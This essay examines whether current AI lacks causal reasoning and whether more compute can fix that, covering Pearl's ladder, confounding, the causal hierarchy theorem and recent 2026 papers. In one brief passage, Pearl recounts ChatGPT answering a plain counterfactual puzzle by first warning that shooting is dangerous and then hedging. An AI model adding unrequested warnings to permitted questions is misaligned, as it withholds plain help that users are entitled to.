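# Whether Current AI Lacks Causal Reasoning, and Whether That Limits What More Compute Can Do

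## Causal questions and returns to compute: the basic ideas

Causal reasoning is the ability to work out what causes what, what an action would change, or what would have happened otherwise. A doctor uses it to choose a treatment, and a court uses it to assign blame for an accident. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting text, and researchers disagree about whether this can produce causal reasoning. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who built much of the modern mathematics of causation, has argued that it cannot. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he held that systems that only fit patterns in data face limits that better fitting will not remove. If so, extra computing power should at some point stop helping. Other researchers think that language models form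 causal models of the world as they grow, or that different training data and tools would close any remaining gap.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. Association concerns what goes with what. For example, a shop can learn from its receipts that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what happens if we act, such as how much toothpaste the shop will sell if it doubles the price. Its records may include weeks when the price was high, but there was a reason for that, perhaps a shortage, and customers may react differently when the reason is absent. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened had we acted differently, such as whether a headache that went away after someone took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

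Intervention questions are typically about the future and counterfactual questions about the past, a contrast that *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) also draws. The aspirin question asks about an alternative to an outcome that has already happened. No experiment can answer it for one person on one evening, since nobody can both take the pill and not take it. Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse is not generally true. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proved that data from one level of the hierarchy are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level.

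### Structural causal models, graphs and do(X)

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, stating how its causes and chance together produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and yes-or-no variables take the value 1 or 0:

- gas level = gas connected × knob
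- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these have a direction, with causes on the right and the effect on the left. The grill equations are deterministic, but most models add a term to each equation for influences the modeller has not listed, and give that term a probability distribution. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a graph (knob → gas level → flame → meat cooked), which shows what depends on what but omits the arithmetic.

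The notation do(X) stands for setting X by outside action rather than observing its value. Working out do(flame = 1) means replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leaving the other equations alone. Someone might set the flame this way by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. The meat then comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3. Seeing a value, unlike setting it, gives information about its causes, so a cook who merely sees a low flame can conclude that the knob is probably low.

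The distinction matters most when two things share a cause. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) give the example of ice cream sales and crime, which both rise in hot weather. Crime is higher on days when more ice cream is sold, but closing every ice cream shop would not change the amount of crime. Temperature is a confounder here, meaning a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither causes the other.

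### A drug that looks harmful and helps

Confounding can do worse than invent a link; it can reverse one. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones, with these results:

| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
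| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Within each group, the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points. In the bottom row, which combines the groups, it appears to do harm, since 58% of those who took it recovered against 72% of those who did not. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the drug went mainly to people who were less likely to recover with or without it. They made up 80% of those who took the drug, so the average recovery rate was 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. They made up only 20% of those who did not take it, so the average there was 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80% = 72%.

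What the hospital wants to know is how many would recover if everyone took the drug. Write X for the drug, Y for recovery and Z for severity. In the graph, arrows run from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y. Giving the drug to everyone deletes the arrow from Z to X, because severity no longer affects who gets it. Let P be the probabilities in the hospital's records and Pm the probabilities after this change. Pearl and colleagues derive the answer as follows:

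P(Y | do(X)) = Pm(Y | X), by definition

= Σz Pm(Y | X, Z = z) × Pm(Z = z | X), splitting the patients by severity

= Σz Pm(Y | X, Z = z) × Pm(Z = z), since severity and treatment are now unrelated

= Σz P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The final step holds because the policy alters neither the share of severe patients nor the way a patient of given severity responds to given treatment. That last line is the adjustment formula, and everything in it comes from the records. It takes the recovery rate in each severity group and weights it by the group's share of all patients, instead of its share of those who happened to get the drug:

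- everyone takes the drug: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%
- nobody takes it: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%

So the drug raises recovery from 60% to 70%. Under the hospital's present policy, 65% of patients recover. The derivation also shows why randomised trials work. When a coin flip decides who gets the drug, severity no longer affects treatment, which is what deleting the arrow represents, so the raw difference in recovery rates gives the drug's effect.

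Comparing like with like can mislead when the groups are defined by something the treatment affects. Pearl and colleagues use the example of blood pressure at the end of a study. We can relabel the rows of the table "high blood pressure" and "normal blood pressure" and keep every number. If the drug raises blood pressure and nothing influences who takes it, no arrow runs into X, so the formula reduces to the raw comparison, and the drug lowers recovery from 72% to 58%. The same thousand records support opposite advice, and choosing between them requires knowing which way an arrow points.

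Pearl, in *The Mathematics of Causal Inference* (2013), makes this precise by calling a quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and fit the data must agree on it. The drug's effect is identifiable when the hospital has the right graph and has recorded severity. Without the severity records, it is not identifiable, and the hospital could conclude from the totals only that between 29% and 79% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug, and between 36% and 86% if nobody did, so the drug could help or harm. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic whose physicians give one of two treatments only to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom would recover under either treatment. An observer who sees treatments and outcomes but not ages finds that nobody given that treatment recovers, even though it would cure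 40% of patients if everyone received it, more than the other treatment would.

### A counterfactual in three steps

Counterfactuals need more than the adjustment formula, because they concern a particular case whose outcome is already known. Pearl and colleagues work one through for a student called Joe. The variables are time in an after-school programme, homework and exam score, each in standard deviations above the average, and the equations are:

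- homework = 0.5 × programme + H
- score = 0.7 × programme + 0.4 × homework + S

H stands for everything else about a student that affects homework, and S for everything else that affects the exam score. Joe's values are 0.5 for the programme, 1 for homework and 1.5 for the exam score. What would Joe have scored if he had done twice as much homework?

The first step is to infer Joe's circumstances. Subtracting 0.35 for the programme and 0.4 for the homework from Joe's score of 1.5 leaves S = 0.75, so Joe does better than programme and homework alone would explain. The second step is to change the action by replacing the homework equation with "homework = 2". The third is to recompute the score with Joe's own S, which gives 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. If a school instead set homework to 2 for all its students, the average score would be only 0.8. The two answers differ because the counterfactual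 uses what Joe's actual result revealed about Joe.

The calculation is easy because the equations are given. With less knowledge, the answer may be only a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ted, who worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like Ted, 11% of those exposed to asbestos and 6% of those not exposed develop the disease. Even if exposure were as good as random, the probability that Ted would have stayed healthy without it could be anywhere from 45% to 100%. It is 45% (5 in 11) if asbestos never prevents lung cancer, and higher if asbestos causes cancer in some people and prevents it in others. A larger study of the same kind would not narrow the range. Partly for such reasons, some statisticians distrust counterfactuals. *Causal Inference* (2025) mentions a decision-theoretic approach that avoids them.

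### Why observation can leave the graph open

In all these examples, somebody supplied the arrows. Finding them from data is harder. Let A be how much people exercise, B their mood and C how well they sleep. In the chain A → B → C, exercise lifts mood and a good mood improves sleep. In the fork A ← B → C, a good mood leads people both to exercise and to sleep well. In both cases, exercise and sleep are correlated, and the correlation vanishes among people in the same mood.

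More data will not separate the chain from the fork, because the fork can generate any set of frequencies that the chain can. The chain gives each combination of values the probability P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B), and the fork gives it P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B). The first two factors in each product are two ways of writing the probability of A and B together, and the third factor is the same. The difference shows only when someone intervenes. Paying people to exercise improves their sleep if the chain is right but not if the fork is. Graphs that imply the same pattern of dependence and independence are called Markov equivalent, and the reversed chain, A ← B ← C, is equivalent to both.

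Observation can settle some causal questions. Suppose that exercise and sleep each lift mood and are otherwise unconnected (A → B ← C). They are then unrelated overall but related among people in the same mood, since a cheerful person who took no exercise has probably slept well. If there are no hidden common causes and no effects cancel exactly, only this graph produces that pattern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Knowing which events came first can also fix the whole graph, again if there are no hidden common causes. If effects are linear, even two variables are enough to tell cause from effect, unless the chance terms follow a bell curve. Hidden common causes make the graph harder to identify because they add more graphs that fit the same data.

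### Four abilities that the debate often merges

"Causal reasoning" in arguments about AI covers at least four abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.

Recalling causal facts is the most modest ability. A system that has read that smoking causes cancer can repeat this causal knowledge without making any inference. Calculating from a given causal model is a separate ability. Someone supplies the graph and the percentages, and the task is to arrive at 70% and not 58%. A medical student might know from a textbook that the drug works but be unable to do this calculation, while a statistician could do it without having heard of the drug.

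Inferring causes from data, or causal discovery, means working out the arrows from the records alone, or recognising that the records are not enough to determine them. Choosing experiments means deciding which variables to change to find the arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that interventions can always reveal the complete graph if there are no hidden common causes, although an experimenter who can change only one variable at a time may have to intervene on all but one of them. If there are hidden common causes, changing one variable at a time may not be enough to reveal the graph, but changing several at once is sufficient.

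Much of the disagreement over causal reasoning in AI seems smaller once we specify which ability we mean. Correctly naming the cause of a well-known disease shows that a model can recall causes, but it is little evidence that the model can discover them. A model that fails to work out from a table of numbers which variables cause which may still calculate effects correctly once it is given that information.

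### How language models learn

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of text. At each step they compute the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They then fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or takes actions in a software environment, and a grader or an automatic check scores the results. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

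The prediction stage is passive training, in which the model learns from a fixed record without acting. That record includes more than observational data, which describe what happened without deliberate intervention by the recorder. Text also contains reports of clinical trials, repair manuals and accounts of what broke after somebody changed a line of code, all of which describe interventions that the model did not carry out. Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model's own actions affect what it encounters next. Bareinboim and colleagues accordingly list ordinary supervised learning under association and reinforcement learning under intervention. Pearl aimed the 2018 objection at systems that optimise some property of observed data with no reference to the world outside the data. How far that description fits a model trained in all three ways is disputed.

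### Scaling laws and two kinds of compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a calculation takes. Training compute is what developers spend to build a model, for standard designs about six operations per parameter for every token of training text. As developers increase it, enlarging the model and the data together, the loss on text that the model has not seen falls along a fairly predictable curve, a scaling law. In its simplest form:

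L(C) = E + A / C^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large C becomes. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible part of the loss, and halving that part takes about a million times the compute. Measured this way, the returns to compute (how much performance improves when compute increases) shrink steadily but never reach zero.

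The hospital example illustrates E. Suppose a model predicts each patient's recovery only from whether they took the drug. With unlimited data and compute, it would predict a 58% chance of recovery for patients who took the drug and 72% for the rest. These are the best possible forecasts from that information, but their average loss is still 0.637 (using natural logarithms) because recovery is partly a matter of chance. If the records also list severity, this floor drops to 0.577. Richer data can lower the floor, but more compute can't. The model with a loss of 0.637 has learned everything it can from its records, yet it would still mislead a hospital that took its forecasts for the effects of the drug.

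A scaling law describes average loss, but some skills improve slowly or in jumps while that loss declines smoothly. A deficit in causal reasoning might therefore appear only on tasks that depend on it, where performance would level off as compute increases.

Reasoning compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question after training. Current models write out long sequences of intermediate steps, try several approaches and check their results, using about two operations per parameter for each token they produce. This doesn't change the parameters or, by itself, add new observations. Longer reasoning could help a model calculate from a causal model it already has, but it is harder to see how it could help the model choose between a causal chain and a fork that fit the data equally well, unless the model also runs an experiment or looks something up.

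A deficit in any of the four causal reasoning abilities would not by itself show that the returns to compute are limited. A model might be poor at causal discovery today and improve steadily with scale. Or the weakness might be permanent but matter little, because the model can use a statistics program to solve the problem. The scaling hypothesis is the view that existing methods will reach general human-level ability given enough compute and data. A causal deficit would count against this view only if it persisted with scale and also blocked something that general ability requires.

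## The case that no amount of compute can supply causal reasoning

Pearl's case against scaling rests on a theorem about data. If a system's data are compatible with two different causal explanations, fitting the data better will not reveal which one is true. Whether this limits language models depends on what their training data contain, and Pearl has changed his mind about that since 2018.

### Pearl's argument in 2018

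Pearl compared the learning machines of the time to natural selection. Selection took millions of years to give eagles and snakes superb eyesight, while humans took barely a thousand years to build eyeglasses and telescopes. Pearl attributed this speed to humans' mental model of their surroundings, which they can alter in imagination to ask what would happen if they acted. Machine learning used only the slow method, adjusting parameters in response to a stream of inputs. He wrote that no machine then in operation could answer a question about an intervention it had not encountered before, such as a ban on cigarettes.

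According to this argument, a learning system optimises some property of the data it observes, and observed data, however plentiful, can answer only questions about association. A system that has only such data therefore cannot answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals. Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because it also aims to avoid overfitting. Pearl replied that avoiding overfitting changes only which property the system optimises, and that the limit applies whatever the property is.

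Pearl concluded that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", but he did not rule out causal reasoning by machines. He proposed giving them causal models, and described an "inference engine" that takes a graph, a question and a data set. The engine derives a formula from the graph and the question, such as the adjustment formula in the hospital example, and then estimates its quantities from the data, a task he thought deep learning excels at. If the question is not identifiable, the engine reports failure. In the hospital example, where arrows join every pair of variables, it would also report that no data could contradict the graph, so the answer is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it.

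He took a precedent from ancient astronomy, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The Babylonians predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks, who imagined tubes of fire and an earth riding on turtles. But a Greek, Eratosthenes, worked out how to measure the earth's radius. The example illustrates the idea but proves little. The argument rests mainly on the claim that observed data determine only association, which has been proved.

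### Two coins and one set of records

Suppose X and Y are lamps, each either on (1) or off (0). In the first model, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. In the second, a hidden fair coin sets both lamps, and neither lamp affects the other.

| Model | What an observer sees | Y after do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | both on half the time, both off half the time | on with probability 1 |
| Hidden coin sets both | both on half the time, both off half the time | on with probability 1/2 |

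The middle column is the same in both rows. The last column differs because switching X on by hand cuts it off from whatever used to control it. In the first model, Y still copies X, so it comes on, while in the second, Y still follows the hidden coin.

More samples do not help to tell the two models apart. Any sequence of n observations in which the lamps agree has probability 1/2ⁿ under either model. The ratio of the two probabilities, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one model over the other, is therefore 1 whether n is ten or ten trillion. Someone who starts out thinking the two models equally likely will have no reason to favour either one, however many observations they make.

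A larger network does not help either. Any learner is a procedure that takes in the records, perhaps along with some random numbers, and returns an answer. Since the records have the same probabilities under both models, so do the answers. If the learner answers "Y will certainly come on" with probability p under the first model, it also does so with probability p under the second, where that answer is wrong. Its chance of being right is therefore at most p under the first model and 1 − p under the second, which averages no better than a guess. Longer reasoning about the same records is part of the same procedure, so the limit applies to reasoning compute as well as training compute. In the terms of the scaling law, both models have an irreducible loss of ln 2, about 0.693 per observation, and once a network reaches it, further training cannot lower its loss.

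A learner might still favour the first model because it has fewer parts. That preference would come from the learner's design, not from the records, and it would mislead the learner whenever a hidden coin had affected the records.

Real data can have the same ambiguity. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) discusses the finding that countries which eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.791. The paper gives one set of equations in which chocolate produces laureates and another in which a third factor, such as national wealth, causes both. The first set approximates the data reasonably well. People reject it because they know things about chocolate and prizes that the data don't contain.

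### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the coins are the normal case, not a special one. For a structural causal model M, the second level "collapses" to the first if every model with the same observational probabilities as M also agrees with M about every intervention. Observation would then be enough to answer every interventional question. Likewise, the third level collapses to the second if every model that agrees with M about all interventions also agrees with it about all counterfactuals. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the models for which any such collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. A model drawn at random from a continuous range of possibilities therefore has probability zero of being one of them, just as a random point on a line segment has probability zero of being exactly the midpoint.

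The "almost always" clause is there because exceptions exist. If a lamp is always on when someone puts its switch up and always off when someone puts it down, experiments also settle what would have happened had the switch been in the other position. But this exception depends on probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. If the lamp fails even occasionally, experiments can no longer settle some counterfactual questions.

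The theorem applies only to a learner that makes no causal assumptions. It looks so damaging to the scaling hypothesis because it holds even if that learner has unlimited computation and knows the exact probabilities, which amounts to having infinite data. Observation can still narrow the range of possible answers. The hospital that had lost its severity records could put the recovery rate under universal treatment between 29% and 79%.

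### How much information is missing

The theorem shows that something is missing, but not how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing part in bits. It defines the gap between two levels as the length of the shortest program that outputs all the answers at the higher level when given all the answers at the lower level. The program can run for any length of time, so the measure already allows for unlimited compute.

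Emadi's first construction extends the copying lamp to n variables. One variable follows a fair coin, and every other variable copies its parent in a tree. An observer sees all the variables at 1 half the time and all of them at 0 half the time, whatever the tree, and so learns nothing about which tree it is. Interventions do reveal the tree, because setting one variable to 0 forces everything below it to 0 and leaves the rest to the coin. There are nⁿ⁻¹ possible trees, which is nine for three variables and a billion for ten. For nearly every tree, the gap is about (n − 1) × log₂ n bits, or 30 bits for ten variables.

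The gap grows faster in the second construction, which has one root and two layers of m variables each, with each of the m² possible arrows between the layers present or absent. Here too, every graph produces the same observations. For a system of 201 variables (m = 100), the gap is about 10,000 bits for nearly every graph. If the graph is chosen at random, a learner that only observes recovers the intervention answers with probability at most 1 in 2 to the power m², however many observations it collects. An experimenter who sets the first-layer variables one at a time needs only m experiments, if each one reveals the resulting probabilities exactly.

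Running every possible experiment can still leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose one fair coin sets X and a second sets U. In one model, Y equals U. In another, Y equals U when X is 0 and the opposite of U when X is 1. In both models, Y is 1 half the time, whatever value an experimenter gives X. Now suppose X was 0 and Y was 1. Had X been 1, Y would have been 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. In Emadi's counterfactual constructions, a gap remains even for someone who knows the result of every intervention that fixes variables at chosen values. That gap grows in proportion to n, and in the strongest version to n².

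Emadi designed these systems to hide their structure, and the gap between observing and intervening depends heavily on what the learner already knows. The gap shrinks to a constant if the learner knows the graph, the chance terms are independent, and every combination of values can occur. It can again grow in proportion to n if there are hidden common causes, even when the learner knows the graph of the observed variables.

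No computation can derive those ten thousand bits from the observations, but a file that encodes the arrows would supply all of them and might close the gap. The file would take up only 1,250 bytes, less than most emails.

### What Pearl conceded in 2023

ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the question of whether such files are already in the training data. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl, his co-author on a popular book about causation, for his reaction to them. Pearl answered that he had had to reconsider his proof, because he had not allowed for the possibility that the training text would itself contain causal information, which a program can cite without having seen any of the underlying data. On whether AI was still confined to the first level, he said that the restrictions "do not hold anymore", because text may contain information on levels two and three.

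Taken literally, this concedes too much. The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, but the assumption that a language model's training data belong to the first level was wrong. Pearl later put this more precisely in *Turing Award Winner*, telling Peterman that language models do not violate the restriction, because they start with information from a higher level.

Pearl ran his own test on ChatGPT in 2023, using a story about a firing squad. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. The correct answer is no, because the second would still have shot. By Pearl's account, ChatGPT first remarked that shooting people is dangerous, then gave a hedged answer. Once told that each rifleman always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough to kill, it answered correctly and named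 the phenomenon, overdetermination, which earned an A+ from Pearl.

He still held that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and no structure in which to place new knowledge. He expected that if it were given an inoculation problem with the same causal structure, it would need the same coaching all over again. Unlike the coin argument, this claim is about how particular systems behave and is based on informal conversation with the chatbots of 2023, so it may not hold for later models.

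Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". After many games, a chess program can learn that one move wins more often than another. According to Pearl, it cannot infer anything from this about a third move it has never tried, and a system that has tried two interventions separately cannot infer the effect of doing both. But chess programs regularly choose good moves in positions that never arose in training, because they generalise from similar positions and can use the rules to look ahead. The rules are a model of what each move does, so the example gives more support to Pearl's view that a model is necessary than to his view that learning systems lack one.

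### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues worked out what it would mean for a system to get its causal answers from text. They start from the same gap in the impossibility argument, which they call a "loop hole": the observational data might themselves contain the causal assumptions the theorem requires.

Zečević and colleagues use the example of altitude and temperature. Someone can learn that altitude affects temperature by collecting measurements from many places and running a causal discovery method on them, or by reading an encyclopedia article that gives the conclusion others drew from such measurements. To describe the second route, they define a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables encode causal facts about other models. Altitude and temperature are variables in an ordinary model, while the fact that altitude lowers temperature can itself be a variable in a meta model.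 A language model trained on text about such facts learns which causal statements tend to go with which words and other statements, so it is still learning associations, though among statements about interventions.

They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is relying on correlations of this kind, and so reciting causal knowledge like a parrot. The conjecture explains why models get some questions right and others wrong, since the text may be false. Their own tests suggested that the models of the time were only "weak" parrots. They add that a model would need to see an infinite amount of such text to answer every causal question this way.

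The conjecture is weaker than the paper's opening statement that language models "cannot be causal". Zečević and colleagues write that a system is causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from. By this standard, a model that correctly recites the effect of altitude on temperature is causal with respect to that question. They deny that the model has understanding, which they associate with learning from physical measurements. But most people also learned how altitude affects temperature by being told, and few would say that a meteorology student understands nothing until she has repeated the measurements.

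Asking about something nobody has written down is a more useful way to tell a parrot from a reasoner. Someone who has read that A causes B and that B causes C can work out what happens to C when A changes, even if no text mentions A and C together. The argument about infinite text assumes that a language model cannot do this in general. No theorem about data rules it out, because the two facts contain all the information needed to reach the conclusion.

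### Pearl's position since the concession

In later interviews, Pearl keeps the concession but gives it less weight. In 2024 he told Molak, in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, that copying somebody's model of the world is different from learning it from data. When the text has no explicit match for a question, he thought, a language model composes a "salad of associations" among the causal models that people have written down. In January 2026 he told Harris (2026), in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, that language models face mathematical limitations that are "not crossable by scaling up". He said they summarise world models written by people instead of discovering them from data. When a language model answers a question about a medical treatment, it draws on the interpretations of doctors who already had a model of the disease. Harris asked whether one could also put in the hospital's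 data. Pearl replied that the ladder of causation, his name for the three levels, sets a limit there.

He told Peterman he would accept a test in which the system is given raw records of patients, smoking and cancer, and some experiments to run, but has no access to articles on the internet. He did not think that current language models could pass. He has also long argued that faking causal answers is as good as having the ability, because a system that had only stored an answer to every question would need an astronomical amount of memory. In his view, that argument doesn't apply to language models, because their answers come from people.

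These interviews mix two claims. The first is that nobody can get causal conclusions from raw correlations alone. This follows from the theorem and applies to people too. Pearl himself said that a language model faced with raw data would have the same difficulty as a human being. The second is that a language model only summarises what people wrote. Pearl says how it does this is a mystery that nobody has decoded. If he is right about that, nobody can yet rule out that the summary includes a working causal model, built from many texts and usable on new cases.

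Pearl told Peterman that he sees no obstacle to reaching human-level AI by combining language models with formal methods for interventions and counterfactuals. When Peterman suggested a fleet of robots that run experiments and feed the results back into a language model, Pearl agreed that this could supply some of what is missing. But he rejects the idea that more data and compute of the present kind will be enough.

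### The kernel obstruction theorem

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) attribute the limit to the training method instead of the data. If they were right, Pearl's concession would matter much less, because a language model would fail at causal discovery even when its input contained everything it needed.

Their theorem concerns "kernel-type" predictors. Such a predictor turns each input and candidate answer into a list of numbers, called features, and scores the pair by a weighted sum of them. Training changes the weights, while the features stay nearly fixed. Suppose that y⁺ is the right answer to input x and y⁻ is a wrong one. Then:

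s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ≤ B × κ × √(2δ)

Here s is the score, B is the largest allowed size of the weight vector, κ is the largest size of a feature vector, and δ measures how far the two feature vectors are from pointing in the same direction. With B = 10, κ = 1 and δ = 0.0002, the right answer can score at most 0.2 higher than the wrong one. If δ is a hundred times smaller, that limit falls to 0.02.

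Roy and Parbhoo apply this to causal discovery problems stated in words. The input lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and the question is whether a causal claim follows. The number of statements grows with the square of d, the number of variables, while Roy and Parbhoo assume that the right and wrong chains of reasoning differ only in a few words at the end. So δ shrinks like 1/d², and the achievable margin like 1/d. They argue that this holds for fine-tuning, preference training (which uses pairs of better and worse answers) and learning from examples in the prompt.

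The inequality fails as stated because its proof assumes that the two feature vectors have equal length. If they point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 1/2, then δ is 0 and the formula allows no margin, but the true margin can be as large as B/2. Scaling all the vectors to the same length fixes this. The corrected inequality is a general fact about near-identical inputs and doesn't involve causation, so it would apply equally to two long contracts that differ by one "not".

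Even with the repair, the obstacle grows slowly. To keep the margin constant, B has to grow in proportion to d, so going from 6 variables to 24 requires weights four times as large. The impossibility depends on Roy and Parbhoo's assumption that B is a fixed constant, which they justify on the grounds that small training updates keep it bounded.

The theorem's assumptions fit reasoning models poorly. It assumes the lazy regime, an idealisation of very wide networks whose parameters barely move in training, so their features stay nearly fixed. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that a network must leave this regime to learn new features, and their summary lists leaving it as a way to escape the theorem. They do not analyse reinforcement learning or the long first stage of training on text, in which networks acquire their features. The theorem also assumes a choice between two texts that differ only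 at the end, which reasoning models do not have to make. A model can list the independent pairs, eliminate graphs one by one and refer back to its notes, so correct and incorrect attempts diverge long before the final answer. The theorem might still describe light fine-tuning of a network that answers without writing out intermediate steps.

### The chain, the fork and the test

The leading example has a more basic problem. It compares a chain (V₁ → V₂ → V₃) with a fork (V₁ ← V₂ → V₃), which are Markov equivalent, as the example of exercise, mood and sleep showed. Roy and Parbhoo say that the two graphs produce identical premises but require opposite answers, and that the input contains the information needed to distinguish them because they are not Markov equivalent. But an appendix to the same paper uses this pair to illustrate graphs that only interventions can tell apart.

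The error affects what the theorem can show. In the task as defined, the correct answer is "yes" only if the claim holds in every graph that fits the premises. The same premises and claim therefore have a single correct answer, and for "V₁ causes V₃" that answer is "no", because the fork fits too. A system that cannot choose between chain and fork is behaving correctly. When graphs are not equivalent, their premises differ, and an ordinary algorithm can find the difference by checking the list of independencies. So the obstacle with equivalent graphs is the missing information that the coin proof already describes, and with non-equivalent graphs it is the difficulty of reading long inputs.

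Roy and Parbhoo's remedy, Agentic Causal Bayesian Optimization (A-CBO), surrounds a language model with an external program and leaves the model's parameters unchanged:

1. The model proposes candidate graphs, and the program gives each the same probability.
2. The program finds the yes-or-no question about an intervention that would best separate the candidates, such as "Does C change if someone sets A?"
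3. The model answers that question, with a majority vote over repeated attempts.
4. The program multiplies the probability of each graph that predicted the answer by 0.9 and that of each other graph by 0.1, rescales, and returns to step 2.

The model answers the intervention questions from the same premises as before, without anyone carrying out an experiment, so if those premises fit both the chain and the fork, it can only guess. The convergence proof assumes that the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time, which is the ability in dispute. It also assumes that errors are independent. A model that makes the same mistake whenever the question comes up will lead the program to assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Even if these assumptions hold, the guarantee is modest. With eight candidates and a 10% error rate, the settings used in the experiments, the formula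 guarantees at least a 20% chance of success after one round. In practice, most models took 8 to 12 rounds.

Roy and Parbhoo also need the intervention questions to be an exception to their theorem. They argue that the answers "yes" and "no" remain well separated, but they derive this from the inequality above, which sets only an upper limit on the separation and so cannot show that there is any. Two inputs that differ only in a final "yes" or "no" are the kind of near-identical pair on which the model is supposed to fail.

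The experiments leave the matter open. Roy and Parbhoo extended an existing benchmark, Corr2Cause, to graphs of 7 to 24 variables and tested the methods on 18,000 problems. The correct answer to every one of them is "no":

| Method | 7–10 variables | 21–24 variables | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 69.7% | 35.1% | 52.2% |
| Preference training | 73.0% | 42.9% | 58.0% |
| A-CBO | 91.4% | 79.8% | 86.0% |
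| Always answering "no" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On such a test, accuracy is the rate at which a method answers "no". The fine-tuned model's fall to 35% means it answered "yes" more often on larger graphs. Because the test has no problems whose answer is "yes", it cannot show whether the model had lost the ability to tell "yes" problems from "no" problems. The comparison is also between a fine-tuned network of 355 million parameters and A-CBO running on GLM-5.1, a far more capable reasoning model.

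The evidence for A-CBO is stronger on the original benchmark, which has answers of both kinds. There, A-CBO raised GLM-5.1's score from 34.2 to 93.2 out of 100 without changing the model's parameters. An older model fine-tuned for the task scored 92.0. The gain came from asking the same model more and smaller questions and combining its answers by rule. This uses reasoning compute, so the result is evidence against the idea that the original failure showed a fixed limit.

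### The premise about training data

The coin proof, the causal hierarchy theorem and Emadi's bounds remain once the kernel theorem is set aside. All three are sound, and all three assume that the training data would look the same whichever answer to the causal question is true. This holds for a table of readings from lamps that nobody has touched. It fails once the records include a note that someone switched X on by hand and Y stayed off, because that outcome has probability 0 if Y copies X and 1/2 if a hidden coin sets both. Ten notes in which someone switched X on by hand and Y came on every time would favour copying by 1,024 to 1. Defenders of prediction at scale point out that text contains many such notes.

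So whether the theorems limit what compute can do depends on the question. If people have run the relevant experiment and written about it, the theorems don't rule out a larger model learning the answer from what they wrote. But if nobody has intervened and no background knowledge bears on the question, more compute won't help a human or a machine answer it until somebody collects new evidence.

Many practical questions fall between these two. Suppose a language model has read thousands of repair reports on other lamps from the same factory, nearly all of which had a wire from X to Y, and now receives readings from a new pair that no one has interfered with. The readings alone cannot determine the wiring, but the reports make one answer far more likely. Whether language models learn to apply causal knowledge to new cases in this way depends on how they generalise, which none of these theorems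 describes.

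## The case that models trained by prediction will act on false causes

Even if a language model can absorb causal knowledge from text, it may not use that knowledge when it acts. A 2022 post, *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, argues that causal confusion can lead a model to choose bad actions even when it predicts its training data as well as possible. A causally confused model relies on a feature that predicts the right output in training but does not cause it.

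### From unreliable correlations to bad actions

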